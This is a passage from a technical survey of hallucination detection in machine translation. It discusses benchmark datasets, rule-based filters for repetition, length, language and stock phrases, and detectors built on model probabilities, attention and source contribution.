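Omissions are source words missing from the translation, and they have the same four grades. A translation can have both problems. The German fragment "Selbstangabe) nur geprüfte Dokumente", which mentions checked documents, became "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying." The annotators marked this as both a full hallucination and a full omission.

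Dale and colleagues point out that the grades measure the number of hallucinated words, not the harm they do. In one example the source mentions a former "Speaker of the House", and the Spanish translation uses the chamber's usual full name, *Cámara de Representantes*. The annotators marked *de Representantes* as hallucinated, although a good human translator might well have added it. A detector that reasonably leaves the addition unflagged loses points.

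HalOmi is also unsuitable for testing some kinds of detector. The translation system could not repeat any sequence of four tokens, which rules out most oscillatory hallucinations, and the final set excludes output that was garbled or in the wrong language. Each translation direction also has few examples. At least 3% of them are hallucinations, but in a direction near that minimum this is only about five, so a difference between two detectors could easily be due to chance.

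HAT, which Chatterjee and colleagues published in July 2026, largely solves the problem of size. It has 350,959 annotated samples, more than 100 times as many as HalOmi. Each of its 38 language pairs has about 8,000 to 10,000 samples, divided into training, development and test sets, so developers can also train detectors on human labels instead of artificially corrupted sentences. But its definition of hallucination is broader than the German-English collection's, so a detector's scores on the two are not directly comparable.

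### Output from LLMs

The German-English collection, the two sets by Xu and colleagues and HalOmi all consist of encoder-decoder output and contain no refusals or helpful comments. When Wu and colleagues had leading LLMs translate the source sentences of several older sets, they found hallucination rates close to zero. LLMs may still hallucinate on other sentences. A detector can therefore do well on the older sets without being tested on the failures typical of current systems.

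Vasileva and Sim assembled several sets of LLM output to fill this gap. Four of them are wholly or mostly public:

| Origin of the translations | Number | Labelled as overgeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Problems and other output seen while developing LLM systems | 955 (944 released) | 239 |
| WMT24, a public translation competition | 4,901 | 54 |
| English-Italian translations checked for small additions | 197 | 22 |
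| English-Italian translations with an artificial introduction | 695 | 695 |

The last set imitates chatty models by putting phrases such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation in Italian:" before the translation. Since every example is an overgeneration, a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The competition set has the opposite problem, with only 54 overgenerations among thousands of translations. Vasileva and Sim looked for these among translations that human evaluators had scored from 0 to 10 out of 100, and took their good examples from those scored 100. The set therefore mostly lacks ordinary flawed translations, which a detector is most likely to confuse with pathological ones.

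The set of small additions covers the hardest cases, but it has only 22 examples, so each detection changes recall by almost five percentage points. Its labels are also less certain, because Vasileva and Sim derived them from translators' comments. For example, one Italian translation added "and hoping" after "keeping our fingers crossed". Vasileva and Sim did not label this as an overgeneration, but they could not decide whether it was one.

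In the translation data of HalluciGen, a shared task from 2024, each entry instead has a source and two alternative translations, and the detector has to say which one is the hallucination (*The Two Sides of the Coin*, 2024). Meta's Llama 3, for example, chose one translation because it contained a date, December 5, that was not in the source. This is easier than real detection, where nobody knows in advance whether a hallucination is present, and it doesn't measure false alarms on sound translations.

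Many of HalluciGen's hallucinations are also artificial. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) explains that in the paraphrasing part of the task, annotators who found no hallucination in a model's output wrote one themselves. Wu and colleagues make a similar objection to the translation part, which has 400 examples made by a partly automatic process.

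HalloMTBench, a collection from 2025, contains only natural failures. Four commercial LLMs each translated about 4 million English sentences into 11 languages, one language per sentence, which produced 16 million outputs. Three other LLMs judged the outputs, and those that at least two considered hallucinations went to a team of five linguists. The linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, spread very unevenly across the languages, with 1,025 in Portuguese and only 51 in Chinese.

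Wu and colleagues designed HalloMTBench to test translation models. Because it contains no sound translations, it can measure how many hallucinations a detector catches but not how many false alarms the detector raises. It also lacks any hallucination that two of the three judges missed, so an LLM detector similar to those judges would probably do better on it than on a random sample of hallucinations.

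### How the selection affects comparisons

Any set that relies on automatic selection has this second problem. A detector that catches 90% of the hallucinations in the German-English collection catches 90% of those that at least one of the ten criteria had flagged for the translators. Nobody knows how many others remain among the 1.3 million translations.

The selection also affects false alarms, and here it favours new detectors. Guerreiro and colleagues included the 250 translations with the lowest sequence log-probability whether or not they were good, so the collection contains the worst false alarms of that detector. A later detector may raise just as many false alarms on the 1.3 million translations, but most of them will be missing from the collection.

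The selection criteria may have influenced one of the best-known results in the field. In 2022 Dale and colleagues found that LaBSE, a network that compares the meaning of two sentences, had almost twice the precision of sequence log-probability on the German-English collection. LaBSE was not among that collection's ten selection criteria. Both methods were among the criteria for HalOmi, where they did about equally well on average. The best detector on HalOmi overall, BLASER 2.0-QE, was not used to select its examples. This evidence is only suggestive, because HalOmi also has different languages and a different model, and an attention-based method that was not used for selection did little better than guessing on it.

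Selection also makes hallucinations far more common in the test sets than in ordinary output. They make up 9% of the German-English collection, at least four times the rates earlier studies reported, so a detector's precision there will be much higher than in everyday use. For HalOmi, Dale and colleagues recorded how they selected each translation, so a researcher can avoid this bias by using only the 747 chosen at random, but these include few hallucinations.

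## Detection by simple rules on the output text

The simplest detectors are short programs that count words, measure lengths or search for phrases. They need only the source and the translation, so anyone can run them on a commercial system's output without access to the model, and checking a million sentences takes very little computation. Each rule checks for one visible symptom, such as repetition or the wrong language.

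### Repetition within a translation

The best-known rule, the top n-gram count, looks for loops. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ words, and the version that Raunak and colleagues proposed in 2021 uses sequences of four. The program finds the most frequent four-word sequence in the translation and the most frequent one in the source, and flags the translation if its count is higher by at least 2:

$$\max_g c_y(g) - \max_g c_x(g) \geq 2$$

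Here $c_y(g)$ and $c_x(g)$ are the number of times the sequence $g$ occurs in the translation and in the source. Comparing the two counts avoids flagging song lyrics and other text that should repeat.

In the translation "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia," the most frequent four-word sequences are "is the name of" and "the name of aporia," which each occur twice if we ignore punctuation and capitals. The German source repeats no four-word sequence, so its top count is 1. The difference is only 1, so the rule misses a clear example of an oscillatory hallucination. When the source has no repetition, a four-word sequence has to occur three times for the rule to flag the translation. A model in the 2021 study met this condition when it translated a German sentence about producing 30 million pizzas as a rambling passage about the United States that contained "has been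 in the" three times.

The rule was designed to detect oscillatory hallucinations. On the German-English collection, Guerreiro and colleagues found that it flagged 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations (37%) and no other translations.

The threshold may not be the only reason. In both studies, a translation also had to be among the 1% with the lowest quality. Raunak and colleagues measured quality with LASER, a network that compares the meaning of sentences across languages. Four of their models produced 315 translations that met the repetition rule, but only 2 of these were also in the lowest 1%. The rule might therefore catch more without the quality condition, though perhaps with some false alarms.

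It has done much better on an LLM, probably in part because an LLM stuck in a loop often repeats itself far more than three times. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* applied the rule to hallucinations that another detector had found in the output of ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Meta's Llama 2. The rule flagged between 58.2% (Icelandic) and 86.2% (Chinese) of them. The paper's estimate that most of this model's hallucinations are oscillatory comes from these counts, not from human labels.

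In *SALTED*, Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022) built detectors meant to raise almost no false alarms. They began with a loose rule, ran it on translations of a million English sentences, had people check a sample of 100 alarms, and tightened the rule until every alarm in the sample was right. Their repetition rule flags a translation if its most frequent two-word sequence occurs more than ten times and that count exceeds the top count in the source by 4. The rule is so strict that it would miss their own example of a hallucination, "Hello" translated into Spanish as "Hola ha ha ha ha", in which "ha ha" occurs only three times.

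Repetition rules remain common in 2026, mostly for cleaning text that a model has translated to train other models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses one on training data for a multilingual safety classifier, after one translation provider fell into repetition in over 27% of its Yoruba output. *ReasonXL* (2026), a corpus of translated reasoning texts, has another, as do *Translate-R1* (2026), which trains models to use a translation tool, and *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026), on reasoning that mixes languages. Their limits differ widely:

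| Work | Rejects a translation if |
|---|---|
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | Fewer than 40% of its words are distinct, or any two-word sequence occurs at least four times (only for outputs of eight words or more) |
| *Translate-R1* | The repetition ratio of its ten-character sequences is above 0.3 |
| *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* | A sequence of four characters or four words repeats more than ten times |
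| *ReasonXL* | One token occurs 30 times in a row, a group of two to five tokens repeats 15 times, or a text of at least 200 tokens compresses to an eighteenth of its size or less |

The compression test works because a file-compression program stores a repeated phrase only once, so looping text shrinks far more than ordinary prose. Counting characters helps with languages such as Chinese, which don't put spaces between words.

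In a pilot on five languages, the HaloGuard filter caught every loop that its developers had observed and raised no false alarms on Tamil, Czech or Greek. Its limits suit short prompts, but longer texts need higher limits, like those in ReasonXL, because "of the" can easily occur four times in a page of ordinary English. Even the HaloGuard filter misses the aporia sentence, in which 6 of the 12 words are distinct and no two-word sequence occurs more than twice.

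### The same output for different sources

A second rule compares translations with each other. If a system gives the same output for several different sources, it may be producing a stock sentence regardless of the input. But two German sentences with the same meaning can share a correct English translation. In the human translations that Raunak and colleagues used for training, about 1,900 of some 160,000 were paired with more than one source sentence.

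They used the 1% condition to exclude such harmless matches. For the model trained on repeated targets, it reduced the number of matches in a million translations from 176,184 to 7,280. The lowest 1% of a million translations is 10,000, so the count could not have exceeded 10,000, however often the model hallucinated.

The rule did badly on the German-English collection. Guerreiro and colleagues report that it flagged 47 translations, of which 18 were correct, 19 had lesser errors and 10 were hallucinations. It found surprisingly few, given the many copies of the sentence about friendly staff, probably because the quality condition excluded most of the copies. Guerreiro and colleagues do not name the metric used in that condition, but COMET-QE, which they tested in the same study, missed almost all fully detached hallucinations. If the condition used a similar metric, it would have removed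 the translations that the rule is meant to find.

The SALTED version has no quality condition and requires at least five sources, all of different lengths, with the same output. Raunak, Post and Menezes applied it in January 2021 to 100,000 sentences translated into German by Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They found five hallucinations, the fewest the rule can detect, all from Microsoft. The sources were fragments such as "The Cougars are supposed to play No." and "Downtown L. A.", apparently cut off after an abbreviation. Microsoft's system translated each one as "== Weblinks ==== Einzelnachweise ==", the headings for links and footnotes in German Wikipedia.

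They also tested the system that won the WMT21 news translation competition. On a million English sentences, the repetition and repeated-output rules together flagged 108 translations. On a separate set of 250,000, they flagged one, which was a hallucination, so the reported precision of 100% is based on a single example. At the first rate, they would have flagged about 27. Chance and differences in the text may account for some of the gap, but the repeated-output rule is also more likely to find five matching outputs in a larger collection, so its counts are hard to compare between collections of different sizes.

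### Length, empty output and copied text

A length rule divides the length of the translation by the length of the source and flags results outside set limits. An empty translation has a ratio of 0, while a loop or a long explanation can push the ratio well above 2. *Translate-R1* accepts ratios between 0.2 and 3.0. *CAT-Translate* (2026), which trained small models for Japanese and English, accepts between 0.5 and 2.0 Japanese characters per English character. It reports that the filter was effective against large omissions and added explanations.

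The choice of limits matters for short texts. The German fragment that became "Brussels" has 28 characters and its translation has 8, a ratio of 0.29. A lower limit of 0.5 would catch this, but 0.2 would not. No single pair of limits suits every language, because some scripts need far fewer characters than others. *PosIR* (2026), which used Alibaba's Qwen3 to translate a search benchmark, therefore looked for unusual lengths separately in each language and subject area, and was stricter about long outputs than short ones.

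A length rule can also compare two translations of the same source. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* used an LLM to improve the output of encoder-decoder models, but kept the LLM's version only if it had less than twice as many words as the original translation. This guards against added commentary without needing a list of phrases that might introduce it.

Length rules can't detect a translation that copies the source. *Translate-R1* rejects a translation if its chrF score against the source is above 0.9. This works well for full sentences, but a web address, a product code or "1/3" may be correct when copied. *HaloGuard 1.0* discards near-empty replies such as "None" and "N/A".

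Developers can also apply such rules to training data, before a model learns to hallucinate from it. Raunak, Post and Menezes trained three English-German models and counted hallucinations in a million translations from each. The model trained on unfiltered data produced 37. A conventional filter on sentence length, length ratio and language reduced the count to 0, and a filter built from the SALTED detectors reduced it to 8. BLEU again did not reflect the difference, at 32.4 for the unfiltered model and 31.4 for the conventionally filtered one.

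### Language identification

The usual tool for detecting off-target translations is a language identifier, a small classifier that estimates which language a text is in. In *TransClean*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) ran the identifier fastText, with a confidence threshold of 60%, on translations from 12 LLMs in 22 language pairs. They also searched the translations for English phrases that introduce explanations.

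The identifier classifies the output as a whole, so it can flag a correct translation that comes with a long explanation in English. Google's Gemma 3 27B appeared to use the wrong language in 31.82% of cases with each of two simple prompts, exactly the proportion that would result if every output in seven of the 22 language pairs were flagged. When the prompt asked for only the translation, the figure dropped to 0.46%, so the added explanations probably triggered the flags, rather than translations in the wrong language.

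Very short texts are also difficult. For example, the translation of the heading "Small arms" could be either Chinese or Japanese. A higher confidence threshold reduces false alarms on such texts but misses more off-target output. For full sentences in clearly different languages, identification is reliable enough that a larger model is rarely needed.

### Phrase lists for refusals and prefaces

Refusals, prefaces and comments tend to use stock phrases that a program can search for, such as "I apologize, but", "Here is the translation" or "Explanation:". Qian and Scherrer combined this phrase search with a language identifier, flagging an output if either method detected a problem. They report an accuracy of 98.27% on 1,100 real examples of unwanted text and 87.26% on 8,800 artificial ones.

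Both figures are less impressive than they look. The candidates for the real examples were found with the same detector, so text that it misses was unlikely to be included. Three quarters of the artificial examples contain unwanted text, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 75%.

False alarms may also have inflated the estimates of how often LLMs add explanations. When the prompt asked for only the translation, the phrase search flagged between 2.6% and 3.4% of the output from ten of the twelve models, even though the models differ greatly in size and in how they behave with other prompts. Some of the flagged outputs may be correct translations that contain a listed word, for example because the source text mentions an explanation.

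Most phrase lists are in English, but a model can refuse in any language. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a refusal in Swahili that passed an English phrase search and entered the data under a harmless label. Its developers then switched to comparing the meaning of each output with stored refusals. *PosIR* combined a blacklist with language detection in the first of two filtering stages. The two stages together found 2,249 refusals, including 1,378 in Arabic and 323 in Korean.

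Models can also leak their instructions in translated form. In a few percent of the samples in *ReasonXL*, the translation model copied its list of instructions into the output, in the target language and with different wording each time. Searching for fixed phrases failed, so the developers searched for a numbered list of at least six items that mentioned both the typesetting system LaTeX and a verb for translating. In the German data, they used this rule to repair 36,452 samples and discard another 18,487 in which the instructions had replaced the reasoning.

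Such rules work well because they are written for one prompt and one kind of text, so they would need rewriting for another. Formatting rules are easier to reuse. *CAT-Translate* removes translations with more than twice as many Markdown formatting characters as the source, which catches added headings and bullet points in any language.

A good translation can follow a preface such as "Translation:". Wu and colleagues listed prefaces that Gemma-2-2B often wrote, including this one and its Russian equivalent. When they amplified a feature that helps the model begin translating, the rate of such prefaces in Arabic output rose from 46.4% to 77.1%, while hallucinations became rarer. A program that discards every output with a preface would therefore lose many good translations, so it makes more sense to remove the preface and check the rest.

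### Why fluent detached text escapes

"The staff were very friendly and helpful", as a translation of the German sentence about opening the windows, is in the right language, repeats nothing and contains no stock phrase. It has 41 characters and the German has 79, a ratio of 0.52, which is within the limits of *Translate-R1*. Only the repeated-output rule could flag it, and only if the same sentence has already appeared as the translation of other sources. A service that checks each translation separately would have to store earlier output to apply that rule.

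Of the 208 hallucinations labelled strongly or fully detached in Guerreiro and colleagues' dataset, the n-gram rule caught none and the repeated-output rule caught 8. Such rules are even less likely to catch small additions by LLMs. Vasileva and Sim describe how a model inserted North Korea into the Dutch sentence about a missile program, which changed the length only slightly and left the language and style intact. A detector can catch this addition only by checking whether the source mentions North Korea.

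## Detection from the translation model's own probabilities and attention

A translation model computes numbers that don't appear in its output, such as the probability of each word and the attention that each source word receives. Some of these numbers differ between the sentence about friendly staff and a sound translation, so they can reveal fluent hallucinations that rules applied to the output miss. A detector that uses them needs no reference translation or second model, but it needs access to the model that wrote the translation. Guerreiro and colleagues released the model behind their German-English collection, which has let later researchers compute new signals for the same 3,415 translations. These studies usually multiply ROC AUC by 100, so random guessing scores 50.

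### Sequence log-probability

The simplest signal is the sequence log-probability, averaged over the $L$ tokens of the translation:

$$\frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{L}$$

If a model gives five tokens the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the average log-probability is −0.20 (using natural logarithms). With 0.3, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, it is −0.99, which is more suspicious. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long translations from scoring worse just because of their length.

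The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the signal takes almost no extra computation, but Guerreiro and colleagues found that it was the best of their detectors that work without references and about as good as COMET, which uses them. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) reports a ROC AUC of 83.4 for it on the same data. To catch 90% of the hallucinations, however, the detector also had to flag 59% of the other translations, or about 1,840 false alarms for 265 hallucinations caught. The false-alarm rate should be lower on ordinary text, because the dataset deliberately includes many translations with a low log-probability.

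Log-probability is much better at finding fully detached hallucinations (95.6) than oscillatory ones (71.1). This is likely because each repetition makes the next one more probable, which raises the translation's average log-probability.

Log-probability failed on the two collections that Xu and colleagues built from text unlike their models' training data. The ROC AUC was 49.8 for English to Chinese and 37.7 for German to English, where hallucinations tended to have higher probabilities than the other translations. Xu and colleagues found examples showing that a faithful translation could score badly because it contained rare words, while a hallucination made of common words could score well. This fits Wang and Sennrich's finding that, on unfamiliar text, a model gives a correct translation hardly more probability than a random sentence from its training domain. Log-probability therefore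 seems least reliable on unfamiliar text, where hallucinations are most common.

A low probability can also mean that several words would be equally good. "Ich werde anfangen" can be translated as "I will begin" or "I will start". The probabilities of all possible tokens must sum to one, so a model trained on both versions equally often can give each verb a probability of only about 0.5. Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, added a second output layer that scores each token separately, so that "begin" and "start" can both score close to 1. They trained this layer to give the reference word a high score and ten randomly drawn words low scores. They excluded from the draw any word that the original model scored as a strong candidate, since it might be a synonym.

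For English-German translations by Tower, an LLM specialised for translation, the new scores correlated at 0.47 with translation quality, compared with 0.15 for ordinary probabilities. For OLMo, a small general-purpose LLM, the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.61, slightly above the 0.59 of the trained quality estimator CometKiwi. Dinh and Niehues took their quality scores from a learned metric that uses references, not from human ratings. They also measured general quality, so it remains open whether the new layer would find more of the pathological translations.

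Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, looked for individual wrong words in the output of Aya-23-35B, a multilingual LLM. They measured average precision, which summarises the share of correct alarms over all thresholds. Random guessing scored 0.05, and the log-probability of each word scored 0.08. The entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when probability is spread over many candidate words, scored 0.10. A trained error detector scored 0.16. Most of these errors are much smaller than hallucinations, so the results show only that an LLM's probabilities contain some information about its mistakes.

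*Fact over Fiction* argues that standard uncertainty measures are not enough for languages with little training data, and combines log-probability with a trained detector and a measure of sentence similarity. When translating from Sinhala, a model may invent a subject or auxiliary verb that English grammar requires but that has no direct counterpart in the source. Log-probability is unlikely to flag the invented word, because English grammar makes it probable.

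### Disagreement between repeated translations

Many models train with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. If dropout stays on during translation, the same source can produce a different output each time. Guerreiro and colleagues generated ten such alternatives $h_1, \ldots, h_{10}$ for each source and measured their average similarity to the original translation $y$:

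$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \text{sim}(h_i, y)$$

The detector measures similarity with METEOR, a metric based on matching words. If the original translation is about hotel staff but most of the alternatives are about windows and views, the average similarity will be low and the detector will flag the translation.

This method found a good proportion of the hallucinations, which suggests that most of them are unstable. But it requires ten extra translations per sentence, and log-probability had already flagged most of the hallucinations the method found. The instability is more useful for replacing a translation after a detector flags it.

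Dropout helped more with finding individual wrong words. Sarti and colleagues measured how much each word's log-probability varied over ten runs with dropout. On the output of mBART-50, an encoder-decoder model, this variance had an average precision of 0.47, compared with 0.43 for plain log-probability and 0.34 for guessing. It also scored higher than the trained error detector XCOMET in its default form (0.42 to 0.43), but lower than a version that used XCOMET's confidence scores (up to 0.56).

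Sarti and colleagues could not use the method on Aya because its layers have no dropout. An LLM can instead produce varied outputs by sampling words according to their probabilities. Dinh and Niehues sampled ten outputs per input and measured the model's uncertainty over them, but found this measure less informative about quality than their extra output layer.

### Simple measures of attention

For encoder-decoder models, Guerreiro and colleagues tested two measures designed to find translations in which most of the attention goes to the last source token. Both average the attention weights in the decoder's last layer over its heads, which are attention mechanisms that run in parallel.

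Measuring the share of attention on the end token directly did not work, since almost all the translations it flagged were correct. Counting the source words that the model ignored worked much better. If $a_j$ is the total attention that source word $j$ receives from the whole translation, the score is the share of the $n$ source words for which this total is below 0.2:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_j < 0.2]$$

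This score depends on the length of the translation. Suppose four source words receive 2%, 3%, 5% and 90% of the attention. Since each token's attention adds up to 1, a translation with five tokens gives totals of 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 4.50, so two of the four words count as ignored. With 20 tokens, the totals are four times as large and no word counts as ignored. A long loop can therefore go undetected, which may help explain why the measure scored only 59.5 on oscillatory hallucinations but 95.8 on fully detached ones.

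The measure probably succeeds because it detects more than the pattern it was designed for. It also finds translations in which attention is concentrated on punctuation or other uninformative tokens. In some flagged translations, attention moved along the source word by word, and these were typically incomplete rather than hallucinated.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend log-probability instead, because it flagged nearly all the hallucinations that this measure found. They also warn that attention weights may not show what a model's prediction depends on.

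### Optimal transport

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues replaced these measures with a general test of whether the attention is unusual. They average the attention over all the tokens of a translation, which gives each source token $j$ a share $\pi_j$, with the shares summing to 1. They then use optimal transport, which treats two distributions as piles of earth and finds the way to turn one into the other with the least work. That amount of work is called the Wasserstein distance.

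Their simplest detector compares the attention with a perfectly even distribution. If moving attention costs the same between any two words, the distance is half the summed absolute difference:

$$W = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\pi_j - \frac{1}{n}\right|$$

For four source words, an even distribution gives each a share of 0.25. Attention of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.90 differs from this by 0.23, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.65. The score is half the sum of these differences, 1.30 / 2 = 0.65, meaning that 65% of the attention would have to move to make the distribution even. Attention of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 differs by 0.05 at each word and scores 0.1.

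Good translations don't spread attention evenly over the source tokens, though, so Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues also built a detector that compares a translation's attention distribution with those of real translations. They stored the distributions of the 250,000 held-out translations with the highest COMET scores. For each new translation, the detector selects up to 1,000 stored examples whose length is within 10% of the new translation's and computes the distance to each. It then averages the four smallest distances, so a sound translation needs to resemble only a few of the examples.

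In this comparison, the distance between two distributions grows with how far attention has to move, so the position of a peak matters. Suppose the good example has attention of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The distribution with 0.90 on the fourth word is 1.33 away from it. Swapping the last two values of that distribution moves the peak to the third word and reduces the distance to 0.78, although both versions are equally far from an even distribution.

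Choosing the examples at random instead of matching them by length lowered the ROC AUC from 84.2 to 80.7. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues explain that the matching penalises translations that are unusually long or short for their source, which especially helps to find loops. Selecting the examples for quality mattered less, and the score was still 83.3 with translations of any quality.

The two detectors find different failures, so a third uses them in turn. It first measures the distance from even attention. If this distance is greater than for 99.9% of the stored good translations, the detector keeps that score, rescaled to be comparable with the other detector's score. Otherwise it uses the comparison with examples. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues also tried weighted averages of the two scores, but all of them did worse than the comparison with examples alone.

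They tested all these detectors on the German-English collection. The last column of the table gives the share of non-hallucinated translations that each detector flags when it catches 90% of hallucinations.

| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 83.4 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| Ignored source words | 79.4 | 95.8 | 77.4 | 59.5 | 72.8% |
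| Distance from even attention | 80.4 | 96.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 72.2% |
| Distance from good translations | 84.2 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 87.8 | 48.2% |
| Two-stage combination | 87.2 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 | 47.6% |

The gain over log-probability comes almost entirely from oscillatory hallucinations. The combination does slightly worse on strongly detached ones. To reach 90% recall, it still flags nearly half of the other translations, so the improvement is modest for a user who has to check the alarms, although the test set is much harder than ordinary text.

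The combination also missed output that copied the source exactly, because attention then moves along the source much as it does in a good translation. A simple string comparison would catch these copies. Mild repetition is harder to catch, as in one missed translation that described something as "unmistakable in design and design". The rule that counts repeated four-word sequences also missed more than 90% of the oscillatory hallucinations that the combination missed, so adding it would hardly help.

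Scoring the whole collection against the examples took just over four minutes on a machine without a graphics processor. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues found similar patterns for Romanian-English and Nepali-English, where they had to derive the hallucination labels from ratings of translation quality.

### Source contribution

Attention weights show how a layer mixes its inputs, but not how much each source token affects the final prediction. A token may have a large weight but contribute only a small vector, and earlier layers have already mixed information from several tokens. ALTI+, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2022, is designed to account for both. It breaks down each layer's output into the parts that come from each token, measures their sizes, and combines these contributions across the layers. The source contribution of a translated token is the sum of the contributions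 from all source tokens. The detector averages this over the translation, and a low average is suspicious.

Dale and colleagues compared this detector with log-probability on the German-English collection:

| Detector | ROC AUC, all hallucinations | Precision at 90% recall, all | ROC AUC, fully detached | Precision at 90% recall, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9% | 93.5 | 31.0% |
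| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 12.5% | 98.7 | 67.4% |

Source contribution raises the share of correct alarms for fully detached hallucinations from about a third to two thirds, but for all hallucinations, seven out of eight alarms are still false. This was the first test of the idea on hallucinations that a model produced naturally.

Averaging over the translation is probably the main reason for this gap. Suppose the source contributes 60% to each word of a sound translation and 20% to each invented word. A ten-word translation that is entirely invented averages 20%, which is easy to spot. If only three of the ten words are invented, the average is 48%, which may be within the normal range for sound translations. Dale and colleagues found that the scores of strongly detached hallucinations form two groups, one similar to fully detached hallucinations and the other to lesser errors.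 They suggest that the proportion of invented words might explain the split. Log-probability, also an average, shows the same pattern.

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues also tested ALTI+ and got similar results. It scored 98.2 on fully detached hallucinations, slightly better than their own method, but only 73.8 on strongly detached and 71.4 on oscillatory ones. ALTI+ may miss loops because the repeated word often comes from the source, as "aporia" does in the example about an impossible compromise.

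### The introspection classifier

Xu and colleagues had found that the total source contribution was slightly higher in hallucinations than in good translations, which seems to contradict the results for ALTI+. But they provoked those hallucinations by altering the source and measured contribution with another method, layer-wise relevance propagation. This works backwards from the model's prediction, dividing the credit at each layer among the units that fed into it. The two studies also used different models and languages, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

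Their classifier therefore ignores the total and looks at how the contributions are distributed. Part of its input is how much the first and last few source tokens contribute. The rest measures whether the model keeps using the same source tokens as it writes. To compute this, Xu and colleagues divide the translation into $S$ segments of $k$ tokens, average the contributions of the source tokens within each segment to get a vector $\bar r_i$, and compare neighbouring segments:

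$$s_k = \frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \cos(\bar r_i, \bar r_{i+1})$$

The cosine is 1 if two segments draw on the source tokens in the same proportions. Suppose the source has two words, and the first segment of the translation takes 80% of its source information from the first word and 20% from the second. If the next segment reverses these shares, the cosine is 0.47. If it keeps them, the cosine is 1, which suggests that the model is stuck.

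The classifier has nine inputs and fewer than 400 parameters. Xu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 examples, roughly half of them hallucinations they had induced by altering source sentences, so they needed no human labels. It reached a ROC AUC of 91.4 on their German-English test set and 96.5 on the English-Chinese one. The same design scored 70.1 and 68.6 when it used attention weights instead of relevance propagation. Removing the measure of repeated use lowered the scores to 76.6 and 80.0, while removing the contributions of the first and last tokens made little difference to ROC AUC.

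Log-probability did far worse on Xu and colleagues' test sets than on Guerreiro and colleagues' older collection, so the choice of data has a large effect and scores on the two are not comparable. In Xu and colleagues' trial on ordinary news sentences, fewer than half of the classifier's strongest alarms were right. When they flagged a sentence only if a separate sentence-similarity model agreed, eight of the nine alarms were right.

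The classifier most often raised false alarms on incomprehensible translations that still followed the source phrase by phrase. It could also miss hallucinations caused by words the model had not learned. In one example, the German clause meant that goods had been shipped to the Community in the condition in which they were sent for exhibition. The English translation included "would be considered in the Community" and ended with "you will be exclusive". The classifier did not flag it, perhaps because the model still moved through the source as it would in a sound translation.

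### Signals inside LLMs

Companies that offer an LLM only as an online service usually return its text and at most some token probabilities. Their customers can't measure attention or source contribution, so methods that need either one are limited to models that users can run themselves.

Another obstacle is that most LLMs are decoder-only models, which have no separate attention to the source, so the attention detectors above cannot be applied to them directly. Sarti and colleagues measured how widely Aya spread its attention over all the preceding text and found that this measure was no better than guessing at identifying wrong words.

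*Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) examined translation between Chinese and English and found that some attention heads, called "source heads", attend mainly to source tokens, while others focus on neighbouring words or on the words that indicate the task. A detector might use source heads in place of encoder-decoder attention, but researchers would first need to show that attention in these heads changes when a model hallucinates.

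In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) found separate small sets of attention heads for producing the target language and for preserving the meaning, across three families of LLMs and 20 translation directions. Disabling either set disrupted mainly its own function, and steering 1% of the relevant heads made the models translate without an instruction about as well as with one. Output in the wrong language and output detached from the source may therefore leave different traces inside a model. If so, a single attention score would be unlikely to detect both well.

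Source contribution is easier to carry over, because a researcher can still add up the contributions of the source tokens. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) calculated this sum for each generated word in Chinese-English translations by a chat version of Llama 2. Scoring each word separately could reveal partial detachment from the source that an average hides. But the normal contribution changes as the translation gets longer, so a detector would have to account for each word's position.

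In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) tested the averaged score as a hallucination detector. They used the general-purpose Llama 2 and Tower, a version of Llama 2 trained further on translations. Each prompt contained five example translations, and another LLM, Llama 3 70B, labelled the fully detached hallucinations. Low source contribution detected Tower's hallucinations with a ROC AUC of 97.3 from German to English and 88.7 from English to Russian. For Llama 2, the ROC AUC from English to Russian was 52.3, barely better than guessing.

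The difference arises because Tower's hallucinations were usually exact copies of one of the example translations, while Llama 2's were usually not copies. In one Tower case, the sentence being translated contributed only about a quarter as much as the first example's source sentence, and that example's influence rose steeply as the model copied it. Tower's high scores therefore mostly reflect a failure that a program could detect with less computation by comparing the output with the examples in the prompt.

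A low source contribution is also harder to interpret in an LLM, because the model may be using other helpful parts of the prompt. Zaranis and colleagues found that the source contributed more in translation into English than out of it, so one threshold may not suit both directions. The method also uses so much memory that they had to leave out long inputs and study only models with 7 billion parameters.

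A detector based on the features that start translation in Gemma-2-2B could in principle flag a bad translation before the model writes any of it. Wu and colleagues looked for these features at three points in the prompt: the last token of the source, the name of the target language and the end of the prompt.

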